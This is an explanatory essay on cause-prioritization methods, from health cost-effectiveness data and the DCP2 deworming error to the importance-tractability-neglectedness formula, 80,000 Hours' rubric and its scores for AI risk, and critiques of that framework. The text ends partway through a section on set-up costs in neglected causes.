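# Cause-prioritization frameworks and their application to AI risk

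## What is cause prioritization, and how did it develop?

Cause prioritization is the attempt to compare whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming and catastrophe from advanced AI, to decide where the next dollar or career would do the most good. Ordinary charity advice is for donors who have already chosen a problem, such as cancer or homelessness, and want a good organization to support. Cause prioritization grew out of health economics and charity evaluation. From about 2013, grantmakers and career advisers extended it to problems without trial data, including AI risk.

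### One donor, three causes

Suppose a donor with $1 million is choosing among bed nets, campaigns for farm animals, and AI safety research. Malaria, factory farming and AI risk are *causes* (or problems), meaning broad areas of work. Bed nets and a malaria vaccine are *interventions*, meaning particular ways of working on a cause.

The nets are the easiest to price. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd cites the charity evaluator GiveWell for the claim that some charities can save a child's life for $3,000. (Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers.) At that price the donor saves about 330 lives. But some health programs prevent blindness or pain and save few lives, so health economists measure benefits in *healthy years*, which combine length of life with its quality or with disability. They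 count either quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) gained or disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, which are interchangeable for rough comparisons. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Toby Ord (2013) gives the example of a condition that causes ten years of deafness, with a severity weight of 33.3%, and then kills someone five years early. The total loss is 5 + (10 × 0.333) = 8.33 DALYs.

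For the animals, Todd describes a campaign that spent about $85 million over ten years, persuaded hundreds of companies to give up eggs from caged hens, and has so far kept around a billion birds out of cages, at an average of less than nine cents a hen. Another $1 million may spare fewer than the 12 million hens this average implies, because the companies that were easiest to persuade have probably signed. The donor needs to know the *marginal value*, the good done by the next dollar given what is already being spent, and the *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happens with the contribution and what would have happened without it. If another foundation would have paid for the same campaign, the donor's effect is whatever that foundation now does with the money it kept.

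AI safety research has no known cost per life saved. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that this large grantmaker spent $157 million on more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, an average of under $800,000, so the donor could fund slightly more than one typical grant. The grant would most likely not affect whether a catastrophe happens. The case for it rests on *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by one in 24 million is worth about 330 lives in expectation, the same as the nets. No one can observe a change that small, so the donor has to argue for it from models and judgement.

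The comparison so far counts only people now living. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The victims of such a catastrophe would include everyone who might otherwise have lived later. *Longtermism* is the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority now. A longtermist donor would favor the research grant over the nets at a far smaller reduction in risk than a donor who counts only living people.

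### The health data, and the error in them

Health economists were comparing interventions such as nets and surgery long before anyone extended the comparison to AI research. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, compared estimates for 108 health interventions from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a 2006 reference work from the World Bank and partner institutions. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best intervention was therefore about 60 times as cost-effective as the median and 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. Even within HIV and AIDS, education for high-risk groups was estimated to be 1,400 times as cost-effective as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, an AIDS-related cancer. If a funder had split its money equally among all 108 interventions, the top fifth would have produced 80% of the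 benefit.

Todd says these data led him to found 80,000 Hours. His summary adds that the best interventions are about 10 times as cost-effective as the mean, which is 23 DALYs per $1,000 in these data. The mean matters more for a donor's decision because it is the expected result of picking an intervention at random, including the chance of picking a very good one. Choosing carefully is therefore about 10 times better than picking at random, and the larger multiples apply only to someone already committed to a middling or poor option.

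DCP2 ranked deworming second, at $3.41 per DALY, based on mass treatment of schoolchildren for intestinal worms. GiveWell spent months in 2011 tracking down the spreadsheet behind that number. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* lists five mistakes, which together made deworming look about 100 times more cost-effective than it was. Nearly all the estimated benefit came from one symptom, cognitive impairment from roundworm. The spreadsheet assumed that 22% of Latin American schoolchildren had this symptom, when the right share was about 0.23%. It counted all children at risk as affected, though only 5% of them develop the symptom, and it applied a count per million children to a group of about 208,000. It also used a severity weight of 0.463, not far below the weight for blindness, when the right value was 0.024, the weight for anemia. Someone had swapped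 two entries in the official list. A simple cross-check exposes the problem, because the spreadsheet's figures imply that Latin American schoolchildren lost 11.2 million DALYs to roundworm each year, while the official burden for the whole world was 915,000.

Correcting the errors raised the estimated cost of deworming to $326.43 per DALY. In Ord's units, deworming fell from about 293 DALYs per $1,000 to about 3, which is below the median. GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too harsh because it left out long-term effects, and its own estimate was $30 to $80 per DALY. Todd's statement that the top interventions "remained at the top" after correction is too generous to deworming. GiveWell also warned that deworming was the only DCP2 estimate it had been able to examine in depth, so nobody knows how many of the others would hold up under similar scrutiny.

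Ord's essay, published two years after the correction, allowed for error in general terms. He noted that even if the best interventions were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, the best would still be 150 times as effective as the worst. The better defence is that other data sets show a similar spread. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023) collected every comparison its author could find. The ratios below compare the average effectiveness of the best 2.5% of interventions in each data set with the set's median and mean.

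| Data set | Best 2.5% ÷ median | Best 2.5% ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health, poorer countries (DCP2) | 52 | 11 |
| Health, poorer countries (DCP3, the next edition) | 38 | 10 |
| Health, World Health Organization, incremental costs | 93 | 16 |
| Public health, United Kingdom | 120 | 15 |
| US social policy, beneficial programs only | 68 | 16 |
| Education, low- and middle-income countries | 220 | 20 |
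| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 | 8 |

Narrower collections show less spread. The best US criminal justice programs beat the mean of their set by a factor of about 3, the best personal actions against climate change by 3.6, the best tactics for raising voter turnout by 2.7, and the best interventions in a British toolkit for schools by 2.2. A narrow set leaves out the differences between fields, and a small one may contain no outliers. Most of the school toolkit's figures also pool many studies, which reduces noise. This suggests that some of the spread in other collections is noise.

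All these ratios also describe past results. Lottery tickets have very unequal payoffs after the draw, even though they were all worth the same before it. When estimates are noisy, the highest ones usually reflect good luck as well as good results, so they fall when re-estimated. For example, DCP2 estimated that bed nets averted 90 DALYs per $1,000. GiveWell's 2022 figure of just under $5,000 per life, at the customary 30 DALYs per life, works out at about 6 DALYs per $1,000, or 15 times lower. Part of the fall reflects good opportunities that others had since funded, though 80,000 Hours attributes most of it to the original estimate being too high.

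It concludes that the best measurable interventions in an area are actually 3 to 10 times as effective as the mean. It adds a further factor of 2 to 10 for work that no trial can measure, such as research and lobbying, but acknowledges that this range is a guess based on impressions. The evidence no longer supports quoting the 15,000-fold gap as the gain from choosing well, though a several-fold gain looks solid.

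### From charities to causes

A table of interventions doesn't show donors which charities to fund, so charity evaluation added other questions, above all how well a particular organization carries out the work. Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members, according to the podcast Development Drums, commit a tenth or more of what they earn to whatever will most reduce suffering in poorer countries. When the society began recommending health interventions in 2009, it started from the top of the DCP2 list and looked for charities that delivered those treatments competently. It found the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, and two deworming charities. GiveWell came to recommend the same three.

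Evaluators also had to consider benefits other than health. DCP2 had ranked deworming among the cheapest ways to improve health, but GiveWell (2013) explained that it recommended deworming for its effects on children's development, which it expected to raise their incomes as adults. The evidence for those effects is thin. Deworming costs very little, and GiveWell now thinks it probably achieves little but has a small chance of raising incomes a great deal. By early 2023, GiveWell had removed deworming from its list of top charities, which must now show robust results, though it might still fund deworming through other grants.

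The same data also showed differences between causes. In the British public health figures, the best 2.5% of interventions add about 15 healthy years per £1,000, while the average DCP2 intervention averts 23 DALYs per $1,000. A donor who picks an intervention at random in poor countries thus does more good than one who picks among the best in Britain. Todd's rule of thumb is that money does about 20 times as much good among the world's poorest, and that choosing an intervention carefully multiplies this by 5, for a total factor of 100. As a check, he notes that British and American agencies will pay over $1 million to save a life, about 300 times GiveWell's figure of $3,000.

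If choosing among causes could matter more than choosing within one, it made sense to compare causes directly, but not every cause could be measured in healthy years of life. Valuing a hen's release from a cage this way requires a contested judgement about how much hens matter, and no trial measures the DALYs averted by pandemic planning. Around 2013, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, developed an alternative at GiveWell Labs, the branch that looked beyond proven charities. According to *ITN framework*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, he judged each cause by its importance, its tractability and how few others were working on it. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned these criteria into a formula in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted it to rank problems for people choosing careers. Analysts could now score any problem, but the scores relied on estimates,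 often rough ones, whereas the health tables had at least drawn on trials.

GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because it had begun to direct money for many donors rather than mainly for the foundation Good Ventures. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025 and has funded AI safety since 2015. Its chief executive describes its traditional approach as "marginalist", meaning that the last dollar in each fund should do roughly as much good as the last dollar in any other. If it doesn't, money should move between funds. In practice, Coefficient also divides its budget among worldviews, which are sets of moral and empirical beliefs that lead to different rankings of causes.

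### From present people to future people

Cause prioritization had already expanded its beneficiaries to include farm animals, and including future generations expanded them much further. Todd argues that if a child cuts a foot on broken glass left in a forest, the harm is just as great whether it happens now or in 100 years. He calculates that 100 million more habitable years, at one generation per century, would hold a million generations. He then compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilization recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse for people alive today, but enormously worse once everyone who would have lived afterwards is counted.

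That reasoning led 80,000 Hours from global health to pandemics, which it first wrote about in 2014, and by 2016 to AI, which it saw as the most likely source of a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Todd now suggests that work on AI risk is "plausibly another 100 times more impactful" than the best global health work. This factor of 100 has much weaker support than the earlier one, which rests on incomes, prices and trials that others can recheck, as GiveWell did. The new estimate rests on how little money AI risk receives and how large the stakes are, and Todd says that progress on AI risk is much harder to verify.

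Much of the thinking behind this step came from two research institutes at Oxford University, both now closed. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, three years after his first paper on existential risks. The institute counts longtermism, effective altruism and AI alignment among the ideas it helped to start, and lists Ord's health essay among its key papers. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. A university spokesperson said in the Oxford Times that the decision came from a regular review of how best to organize research.

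The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 under its founding director, Hilary Greaves, to bring these questions into academic philosophy and economics. Open Philanthropy supported it, including with two grants worth about $3.1 million for running costs. Its researchers did not all take the same side, and the publications it lists include both Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* and David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, which challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. The institute closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason on its farewell page. Some of the work continues at Forethought, a research group that MacAskill set up in Oxford to study the effects of AI on society.

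## How do importance, tractability and neglectedness combine, and where do the scores mislead?

Karnofsky's three criteria were informal at first. A grantmaker considers how much good solving a problem would do (importance), how much progress more work could bring (tractability), and how few people already work on it (neglectedness, which Karnofsky first called uncrowdedness).

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky rated AI risk extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability, and announced that it would be a major priority that year. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) had provided some evidence for the neglectedness rating. It found only a few small organizations in the field, and two of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each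 had an annual budget of about $1 million. But ratings such as "high" and "reasonable" are hard to combine, so a donor can't use them to decide whether a vast problem with poor prospects should come before a modest one that is easy to fix.

### From three criteria to one formula

The numerical version starts from marginal value, the quantity the donor wants. Cotton-Barratt (2014) gave tractability a mathematical meaning in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* by deriving a formula for the expected benefit per dollar of research. Analysts now use a version that takes only a few lines.

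Let V be the value of solving the whole problem, R the resources already going to it, and p(R) the share of the problem that those resources solve. The good done so far is V × p(R), so the next dollar adds

V × dp/dR.

Now multiply and divide by R. A small proportional increase in resources, dR/R, equals a small change in the natural logarithm of R, so R × dp/dR is the same thing as dp/d(ln R). This gives

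marginal value = V × dp/d(ln R) × 1/R.

V is importance. The middle term is tractability, the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. The last term, 1/R, is neglectedness, because it gives the proportional increase that one dollar buys. The units cancel as follows:

(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase) × (proportional increase ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar.

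Suppose a problem receives $50 million, so another $1 million is a 2% increase. If that increase solves 0.01% of the problem, and solving all of it is worth 1 million healthy years, the extra $1 million is worth 100 healthy years.

In a talk, Cotton-Barratt (2016) called this factorization "mathematically trivial" but defended it because the factors are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Since the factors are multiplied, a problem that scores terribly on one is a poor choice however well it scores on the others. He would not spend an hour helping a bee, though the bee is neglected and easy to help, or work on perpetual motion machines, though hardly anyone else does.

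The formula also applies only to the next dollar or worker. Climate change could deserve more of the world's money in total than almost any other problem, and an extra dollar could still do more elsewhere because so much already goes to it. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, its absolute priority would be high and its marginal priority lower. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a problem is small or that the world should spend less on it.

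### The scoring rubric

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the formula into a scoring system. Because problems differ so much, the rubric is logarithmic, with every two points representing a factor of ten. Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms, so the scorer adds the three scores. The paper calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", and defines solvability by what a doubling of effort would achieve.

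| Points | Scale: cut in extinction risk if solved (percentage points) | Neglectedness: current staff, or annual spending | Solvability: share solved by doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | | |
| 14 | 1 | | |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1, or $100,000 | |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10, or $1 million | |
| 8 | 0.001 | 100, or $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 1,000, or $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 10,000, or $1 billion | 1% |
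| 2 | 0.000001 | 100,000, or $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001 | 1 million, or $100 billion | 0.01% |

A problem whose solution would cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point scores 14 for importance. If 100 people work on it, it scores 8 for neglectedness, and if doubling that number would solve 1% of it, it scores 4 for solvability, for a total of 26. The same estimate can be made without the rubric. The 100 extra workers would together reduce the risk by 1% of 1 percentage point, or 0.01 percentage points, so each would reduce it by 0.0001 percentage points, or one chance in a million. 80,000 Hours' conversion table lists 0.00001 for a score of 24 and 0.001 for a score of 28, which implies 0.0001 for a score of 26, so the two methods agree.

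That figure is an average over all 100 recruits. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of effort solves about the same share of the problem. In that case, the first recruit achieves about 1.4 times the average, a difference of only a third of a point. A larger source of imprecision is that the rubric counts effort per year without specifying how many years the extra worker stays.

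When a problem attracts both money and staff, 80,000 Hours scores its neglectedness on whichever gives the lower score, because that measure captures most of the resources. It also assumes that at least $1 million is going to any problem unless it has searched thoroughly and found less, which caps most neglectedness scores at 10. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as a certain 10% reduction. The scale rubric also has columns for economic output, the incomes of the poor and years of healthy life, and 80,000 Hours describes the exchange rates between them as extremely uncertain.

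Someone choosing a career can add up to 4 points for personal fit. An exceptionally suitable person gets 2 points more than a reasonably suitable one, consistent with the claim that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. So fit can outweigh a substantial gap between two problems' scores.

### The scores for AI

80,000 Hours once published scores for AI in a profile by Robert Wiblin, from around 2017, since it forecasts spending for that year. He gave AI risk 15 out of 16 for scale, based on an estimated 1% to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years. He gave it 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, based on $10 million of annual funding, and 4 out of 8 for solvability, because he thought doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1%.

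The total is 27, which implies that each extra worker would reduce the risk by about 0.0003 percentage points, or one chance in 300,000. Wiblin had stronger evidence for some of the three inputs than for others. He could count dollars and researchers (fewer than 100 people worked on the problem worldwide). For scale, he had surveys of computer scientists about when advanced AI would arrive, but the size of the danger was his organization's own estimate. He supported the 1% with recent results in the field and the argument that a new field's easiest discoveries are still ahead of it, but he conceded that nobody knew how hard the problem was.

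These numbers produced very large gaps between causes. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that the 2016 list of ten areas rated AI over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated area. That is a gap of more than six points.

80,000 Hours later described its ratings in words and gave the estimates behind them. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, its 2022 profile, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at about 10%, and spending on the worst risks at around $50 million in 2020. The wording confused at least one reader, EA Forum user OmariZi, who asked why AI ranked so much higher than factory farming when AI was "somewhat neglected" and "moderately tractable" and factory farming was "moderately neglected" and "moderately tractable". A reply on behalf of 80,000 Hours put the risk from AI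 at about 10%, funding at about $100 million a year and the reduction in risk per doubling at 1%. It estimated that ending factory farming would raise the expected value of the future by 0.01% to 0.1%, and that the problem received $10 million to $100 million a year. It rated the two problems as similar on neglectedness and solvability, and AI as 100 to 1,000 times larger in scale.

On the rubric, those estimates give AI 16 + 6 + 4 = 26. Factory farming gets 10 to 12 for scale, 6 to 8 for neglectedness and, if its solvability is also 4, a total of 20 to 24. AI therefore leads by two to six points. 80,000 Hours has "a reasonable level of confidence" in a ranking when the difference is 4 or more, and treats 3 or less as a close call. By that rule, its own estimates leave open whether AI clearly beats factory farming. The reply likewise described the ranking as partly an overall judgement call.

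AI's total score has hardly changed since 2017. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* now estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which gives a neglectedness score of 6. The tenfold increase in workers lowered the total by two points, and the higher estimate of risk raised it by one. That estimate is very uncertain. The 2022 profile mentions experts who put the risk as low as 0.5% and others who put it much higher than 50%. The scale score is 13.4 at 0.5% and 17.4 at 50%, so disagreement about this one input can change the total by four points, which is as large as the gap 80,000 Hours regards as decisive.

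### Counting neglect once

The EA Forum entry on the framework lists critiques by Wiblin himself and Michael Dickens, both from 2016, and by John Halstead from 2019. Wiblin warned that people who use the informal criteria can count one observation three times, by scoring a problem high on importance, tractability and neglectedness because nobody has worked on it. The lack of work may be why the problem is still important, and it may also make the problem look tractable, since nobody has yet tried the most promising approaches.

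Wiblin's remedy was to judge each criterion while holding the others fixed, for instance by asking how tractable a cause is compared with equally neglected causes. Three months later he set out the quantitative version for 80,000 Hours and mentioned double counting as a fault of the informal one.

The formula counts neglect only once, as long as the scorer measures tractability per proportional increase in resources. Suppose a doubling would solve 10% of either of two equally important problems, one of which receives $10 million a year and the other $1 billion. An extra dollar does 100 times as much good on the problem with the smaller budget, a difference of four points. Someone who thinks of tractability as progress per dollar will count that advantage under both tractability and neglectedness, which widens the gap to eight points, or 10,000-fold. This mistake is easy to make because most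 people would take "tractable" to mean progress per dollar.

Wiblin also found that importance can mean either the size of a whole problem or the severity of each case. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households, illustrates both. While it was testing and popularizing cash transfers, a success could have changed how aid agencies treated the 1 to 2 billion people with extremely low incomes, so the size of that population was the right measure. Once most people in development knew the case for cash, a further donation mainly helped the next recipient, so the right measure was how poor that recipient was. Wiblin concluded that inventions should be judged by the size of the whole problem and the expansion of existing programs by the severity of each case. Comparing an invention with an expansion would be hard in any framework he knew of. Choosing between AI safety research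 and bed nets requires such a comparison.

### Does anyone who can fill in the formula still need it?

Halstead objects to the formula itself. Since its terms cancel, anyone who knows all three factors already knows what an extra dollar would achieve and doesn't need to calculate neglectedness separately. Yet the framework is supposed to help people who don't know this. By the same reasoning, every set of scores that 80,000 Hours publishes for AI, pandemics or nuclear war implies a cost-effectiveness estimate, whether or not 80,000 Hours states one.

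The logic is right, but a product can still be harder to judge than its factors. Hardly anyone could say how much $1,000 spent on AI safety reduces the risk of catastrophe, or would notice if an answer was wrong by a factor of 100. Errors are easier to catch when the question is split up, because people can count researchers, compare published risk estimates, and at least argue about what doubling the field would accomplish.

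However, the formula on its own gives no information about the prospects of further work. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, Fin Moorhouse (2024) observes that the three factors multiply to the marginal value whatever the relation between spending and progress. The formula is therefore true by definition and makes no assumptions, so any information has to come from the inputs. For malaria, experience with existing programs can inform the estimate of what a doubling would do. For AI, the 1% is a guess about nearly the same thing the donor wanted to know at the start. Halstead's objection is therefore much stronger for AI than for malaria, unless there is some independent reason to think that a doubling does roughly as much for one problem as for another.

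Halstead, working with the research team at the charity Founders Pledge, proposes defining tractability as the share of the problem solved per extra unit of resources. Neglectedness then becomes one of several factors that determine tractability. He pictures a curve with resources on the horizontal axis and good done on the vertical axis. Importance sets the height at which the curve levels off, neglectedness sets how far along the curve the world already is, and everything else affects how steeply it rises.

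The evaluator first divides importance by current resources. If one problem accounts for 1 percentage point of extinction risk and has 100 workers, and another accounts for 0.1 points and has 1,000, the first has a 100-fold lead. The evaluator then considers political opposition, the incentives to solve each problem and the amount of coordination required, and judges whether these could plausibly reverse the lead. The evaluator doesn't calculate a total score. Often there is no clear winner, which Halstead thinks people should expect when they know so little about cost-effectiveness.

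Halstead's version changes less than it seems to. Dividing importance by resources gives V/R, so the only factor missing from the formula is dp/d(ln R), which 80,000 Hours calls solvability. In effect, Halstead declines to put a number on the factor that is hardest to estimate. That is more candid for AI, where the number would be a guess, but it also lets the evaluator overturn an inconvenient ranking without saying how much tractability must differ to justify the reversal.

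If one poor person whom no charity has reached counts as a "problem" with no resources, the ratio is infinite, even though helping her does no more good than helping her neighbor. Halstead treats this as an extreme case and maintains that comparing malaria with diabetes still makes sense. But every version of the framework has this weakness, because its result depends on where the evaluator draws the boundary of a problem.

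### Where a problem begins and ends

80,000 Hours acknowledges that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. Malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health, and health in Kenya will look more pressing than health in Costa Rica. Neither result is wrong, but comparing a narrow problem with a broad one can mislead, and 80,000 Hours admits that a motivated person could make a problem look better or worse by redefining it.

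Defining a problem more broadly can also inflate its score. *ITN 201*, a set of notes by Lizka, calls this a "cause-stuffing pump". Suppose an evaluator starts with the problem of vaccinating 100 people, then adds 100,000 more who are extremely hard to reach, perhaps because of a war. Importance rises about 1,000-fold, or six points. Neglectedness stays about the same, because hardly anyone is working on the larger group. A common rule of thumb holds that tractability rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of 100, so the evaluator subtracts at most four points. The cause therefore gains at least about two points, even though the money will still vaccinate the same 100 people.

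This can happen unintentionally. Lizka's example is "preparing for the intelligence explosion", meaning a period of very rapid AI-driven progress. People might naturally say that success would include allocating resources in space well, which adds enormous importance even if nobody alive now has a plan for influencing that allocation.

A related mistake is to define a problem broadly when scoring its importance and narrowly when scoring its neglectedness. For example, someone might score importance by the full benefit of making powerful institutions more sensible, then score neglectedness by counting only the few people who describe their work as "improving institutional decision-making". That count leaves out everyone else whose work makes the same institutions more sensible.

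80,000 Hours replies that it deliberately counts only direct effort, because indirect effort is so hard to measure, and that it expects the solvability score to make up the difference. Its example is ageing, where most progress probably comes from general biomedical research. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose $10 million a year goes directly to a problem, $10 billion of related work helps just as much per dollar, and doubling all of it would solve 10% of the problem. If all the work is counted, the problem scores 2 for neglectedness and 6 for solvability, a subtotal of 8. If only direct work is counted, neglectedness rises to 8. But doubling the direct work increases total effort by just 0.1%, which would solve about 0.014% of the problem, so solvability falls to 0.3 and the subtotal is 8.3.

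The two methods agree, so the reply works in principle. But it fails if the scorer adds the 8 for neglectedness to the 6 for solvability, because the subtotal of 14 represents an estimate about 1,000 times too high.

Lizka doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk of rogue AI close to zero, because some of the danger doesn't depend on research. So if the neglectedness score counts only alignment researchers, the importance score should cover only the part of the risk that alignment research could remove. Lizka suggests defining the problem by the kind of work one intends to count, and lowering its importance score to match.

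### Causes and the projects inside them

Dickens objects that importance, tractability and neglectedness describe problems, but donors fund interventions. For example, a donor might fund a lobbying campaign for a particular immigration bill rather than immigration reform in general. A crowded cause may contain an excellent project that nobody has funded, and a promising cause may contain nothing worth funding this year.

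Dickens would use the framework only for a quick overview, before any serious investigation. He thinks a donor should then find strong interventions in several causes, estimate the marginal impact of each and adjust for the strength of the evidence. When he gave to Raising for Effective Giving, a group that raises money for other charities, he looked mainly at how much it had achieved, how good the evidence for that was, and whether new money would do as much as past money had.

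This is the better method for a donor with a shortlist of established charities, but it works less well for people who have to choose a field before they can see the options inside it. A student deciding whether to study machine learning or epidemiology, for example, cannot yet compare job offers. Karnofsky was in a similar position in 2016, when he announced that he was making AI a priority, partly to get up to speed on the key issues so that he could then make informed grants.

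Cotton-Barratt treats the value of a piece of work as roughly the product of the area, the intervention and the team, so a good area can't make up for a weak team. He also allows that someone with a much better approach to climate change than the usual ones might be right to pursue it, even though the field is crowded. A cause score therefore indicates where good projects are likely to be, and a donor who has already found a specific project should give the score much less weight.

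### Errors that multiply

Even a scorer who avoids all these mistakes has three uncertain numbers to combine. 80,000 Hours advises taking the total with "a lot of salt", because each score is imprecise and adding them increases the uncertainty. Dickens replied that if the total is uncertain enough, there is no point in making the ranking.

How far to trust a gap between two problems' total scores depends on the size of the errors. Suppose each score is typically off by 1 point, a factor of about 3, and the errors are independent. The difference between the totals will then typically be off by about 2.4 points, a factor of 17. A gap of 4 points would be fairly good evidence and a gap of 2 very little, which roughly fits the rule 80,000 Hours uses. If each score is typically off by 2 points, the difference will typically be off by 4.9 points, and even a gap of 4 could easily be noise. For AI,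 the range of 1% to 10% in Wiblin's profile amounts to two points of uncertainty on scale alone.

*ITN 201* also warns that the inputs may not be independent, since they can be wrong in the same direction. Someone who already believes in a cause may overestimate both its importance and the chances of progress, and fail to notice other people's work on it. The total then expresses their existing opinion in numbers, which Lizka calls "conclusion-laundering". The suggested test is to identify which outlook would push several inputs the same way, then change those inputs together. Varying one input at a time makes the result look more stable than it is.

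The top score on such a list is also likely to be too high, as deworming's was in the health data. 80,000 Hours allows for this in a general way. Its scores suggest that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but it doesn't believe the true differences are that large. Very high scores may contain mistakes, and the future is unpredictable enough that work on a seemingly minor problem can turn out to be useful. It recommends using the scores to compare problems, not as absolute figures, and says it considers other evidence before ranking them.

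### When a direct estimate is better

Halstead prefers to estimate cost-effectiveness directly when possible. One of his examples, from the economist Lant Pritchett, compares the economics profession with a well-studied anti-poverty program. Employing 40,000 economists at $150,000 a year each costs $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over 50 years. China's change of economic strategy produced an estimated $14 trillion in extra output. If the profession's only effect over those 50 years had been to make that change 4 percentage points more likely, it would have returned $560 billion, or about $1.87 per dollar, compared with $1.72 for the anti-poverty program. The comparison doesn't require estimating the total size of global poverty or how neglected economics is.

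It also shows that a direct estimate can miss diminishing returns. The $1.87 is an average for the whole profession, but a donor who wants to fund one more economist needs the marginal return. That will be lower than the average if the first few thousand economists did most of the persuading, and the neglectedness score is meant to correct for this. The 4 percentage points are also a judgement, like the 1% in the AI profile.

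80,000 Hours agrees that direct comparison is sensible where data exist and outcomes share a unit, as in much of health economics. It built its framework for other cases, such as political advocacy, where circumstances keep shifting, and original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. But Lizka considers quick scores reliable only for reasonably narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes, and health economists already have direct estimates for most of those. The framework is therefore most reliable where donors need it least. AI risk is broad, speculative and unlike the causes it competes with, so it falls well outside the range where quick scores are reliable.

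The framework is therefore useful but limited. It can show that a problem with very high stakes and only a few hundred workers deserves investigation ahead of a more crowded problem with lower stakes, and people can use it to find which input they disagree about. 80,000 Hours still bases its list of priorities on the same three factors, and calls the list its "best guess". A donor deciding where to give money has to ask which researchers would join if effort doubled, what they would work on, and how their results would reach the companies that build AI systems. With those answers, the donor can estimate the effect of a particular grant directly and use the cause score as a check.

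## Does it matter how much others already spend, and is AI risk still neglected?

The neglectedness score assumes that a dollar does less good the more money a problem already has. The usual reason is that funders take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass childhood immunization, which is extremely effective but already backed by governments and the Gates Foundation, so it is unlikely to be the best use of a new donor's money. Even if funders picked projects at random, they would use up some of the best ones by chance, leaving a careful newcomer with a poorer selection.

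That explains why returns fall, but not how fast. Dividing by current resources gives the right answer only if a 10% increase in resources solves about the same share of a well-funded problem as of a neglected one.

### The logarithmic rule

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argued that this is roughly true of fields that contain many different one-off problems, such as research or lobbying. The costs of these problems range over several orders of magnitude, their benefits vary less, and people solve the cheap ones first. Suppose a field has ten projects at $1 million each, ten at $10 million and ten at $100 million, all equally valuable. The first ten cost $10 million in total, the next ten another $100 million, and the last ten another $1 billion. Each roughly tenfold rise in spending buys ten more successes.

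Benefits then follow B = k ln R + c, where R is resources and k and c are constants. Differentiating gives a marginal value of k/R, so the next dollar does a hundredth as much good in a field with 100 times the money.

If a field's resources grow exponentially, the rule predicts that its output will grow in a straight line. In 1978, Nicholas Rescher described this pattern in science, using counts of first-rate discoveries. New drug approvals in the United States have also followed a roughly straight line while spending on drug research grew exponentially. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage. Cotton-Barratt derives this from the rule by assuming that learning effort is proportional to production and that each breakthrough cuts the remaining cost by a similar fraction.

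This evidence is suggestive at best. Cotton-Barratt concedes that drug approvals may have slowed for other reasons, and other gently flattening curves would look much like a logarithm over a few decades. He also expects returns to be higher than the rule predicts early in a field's life and lower late in it. A study he cites by Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic curve in mature fields but a square-root curve in young ones. A hundredfold rise in resources makes the next dollar a hundredth as useful on a logarithmic curve, but a tenth as useful on a square-root curve.

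### Set-up costs, thresholds and good reasons for neglect

Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes looking for animal welfare problems that nobody worked on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. He had counted the lack of existing work as an advantage, but came to see it as a drawback too. The first group in a field has to build basic knowledge, hire people with no experience of the issue, and find supporters for a cause they have never heard of. Someone who wants to support suicide hotlines, by contrast, can fund an organization that already runs one.

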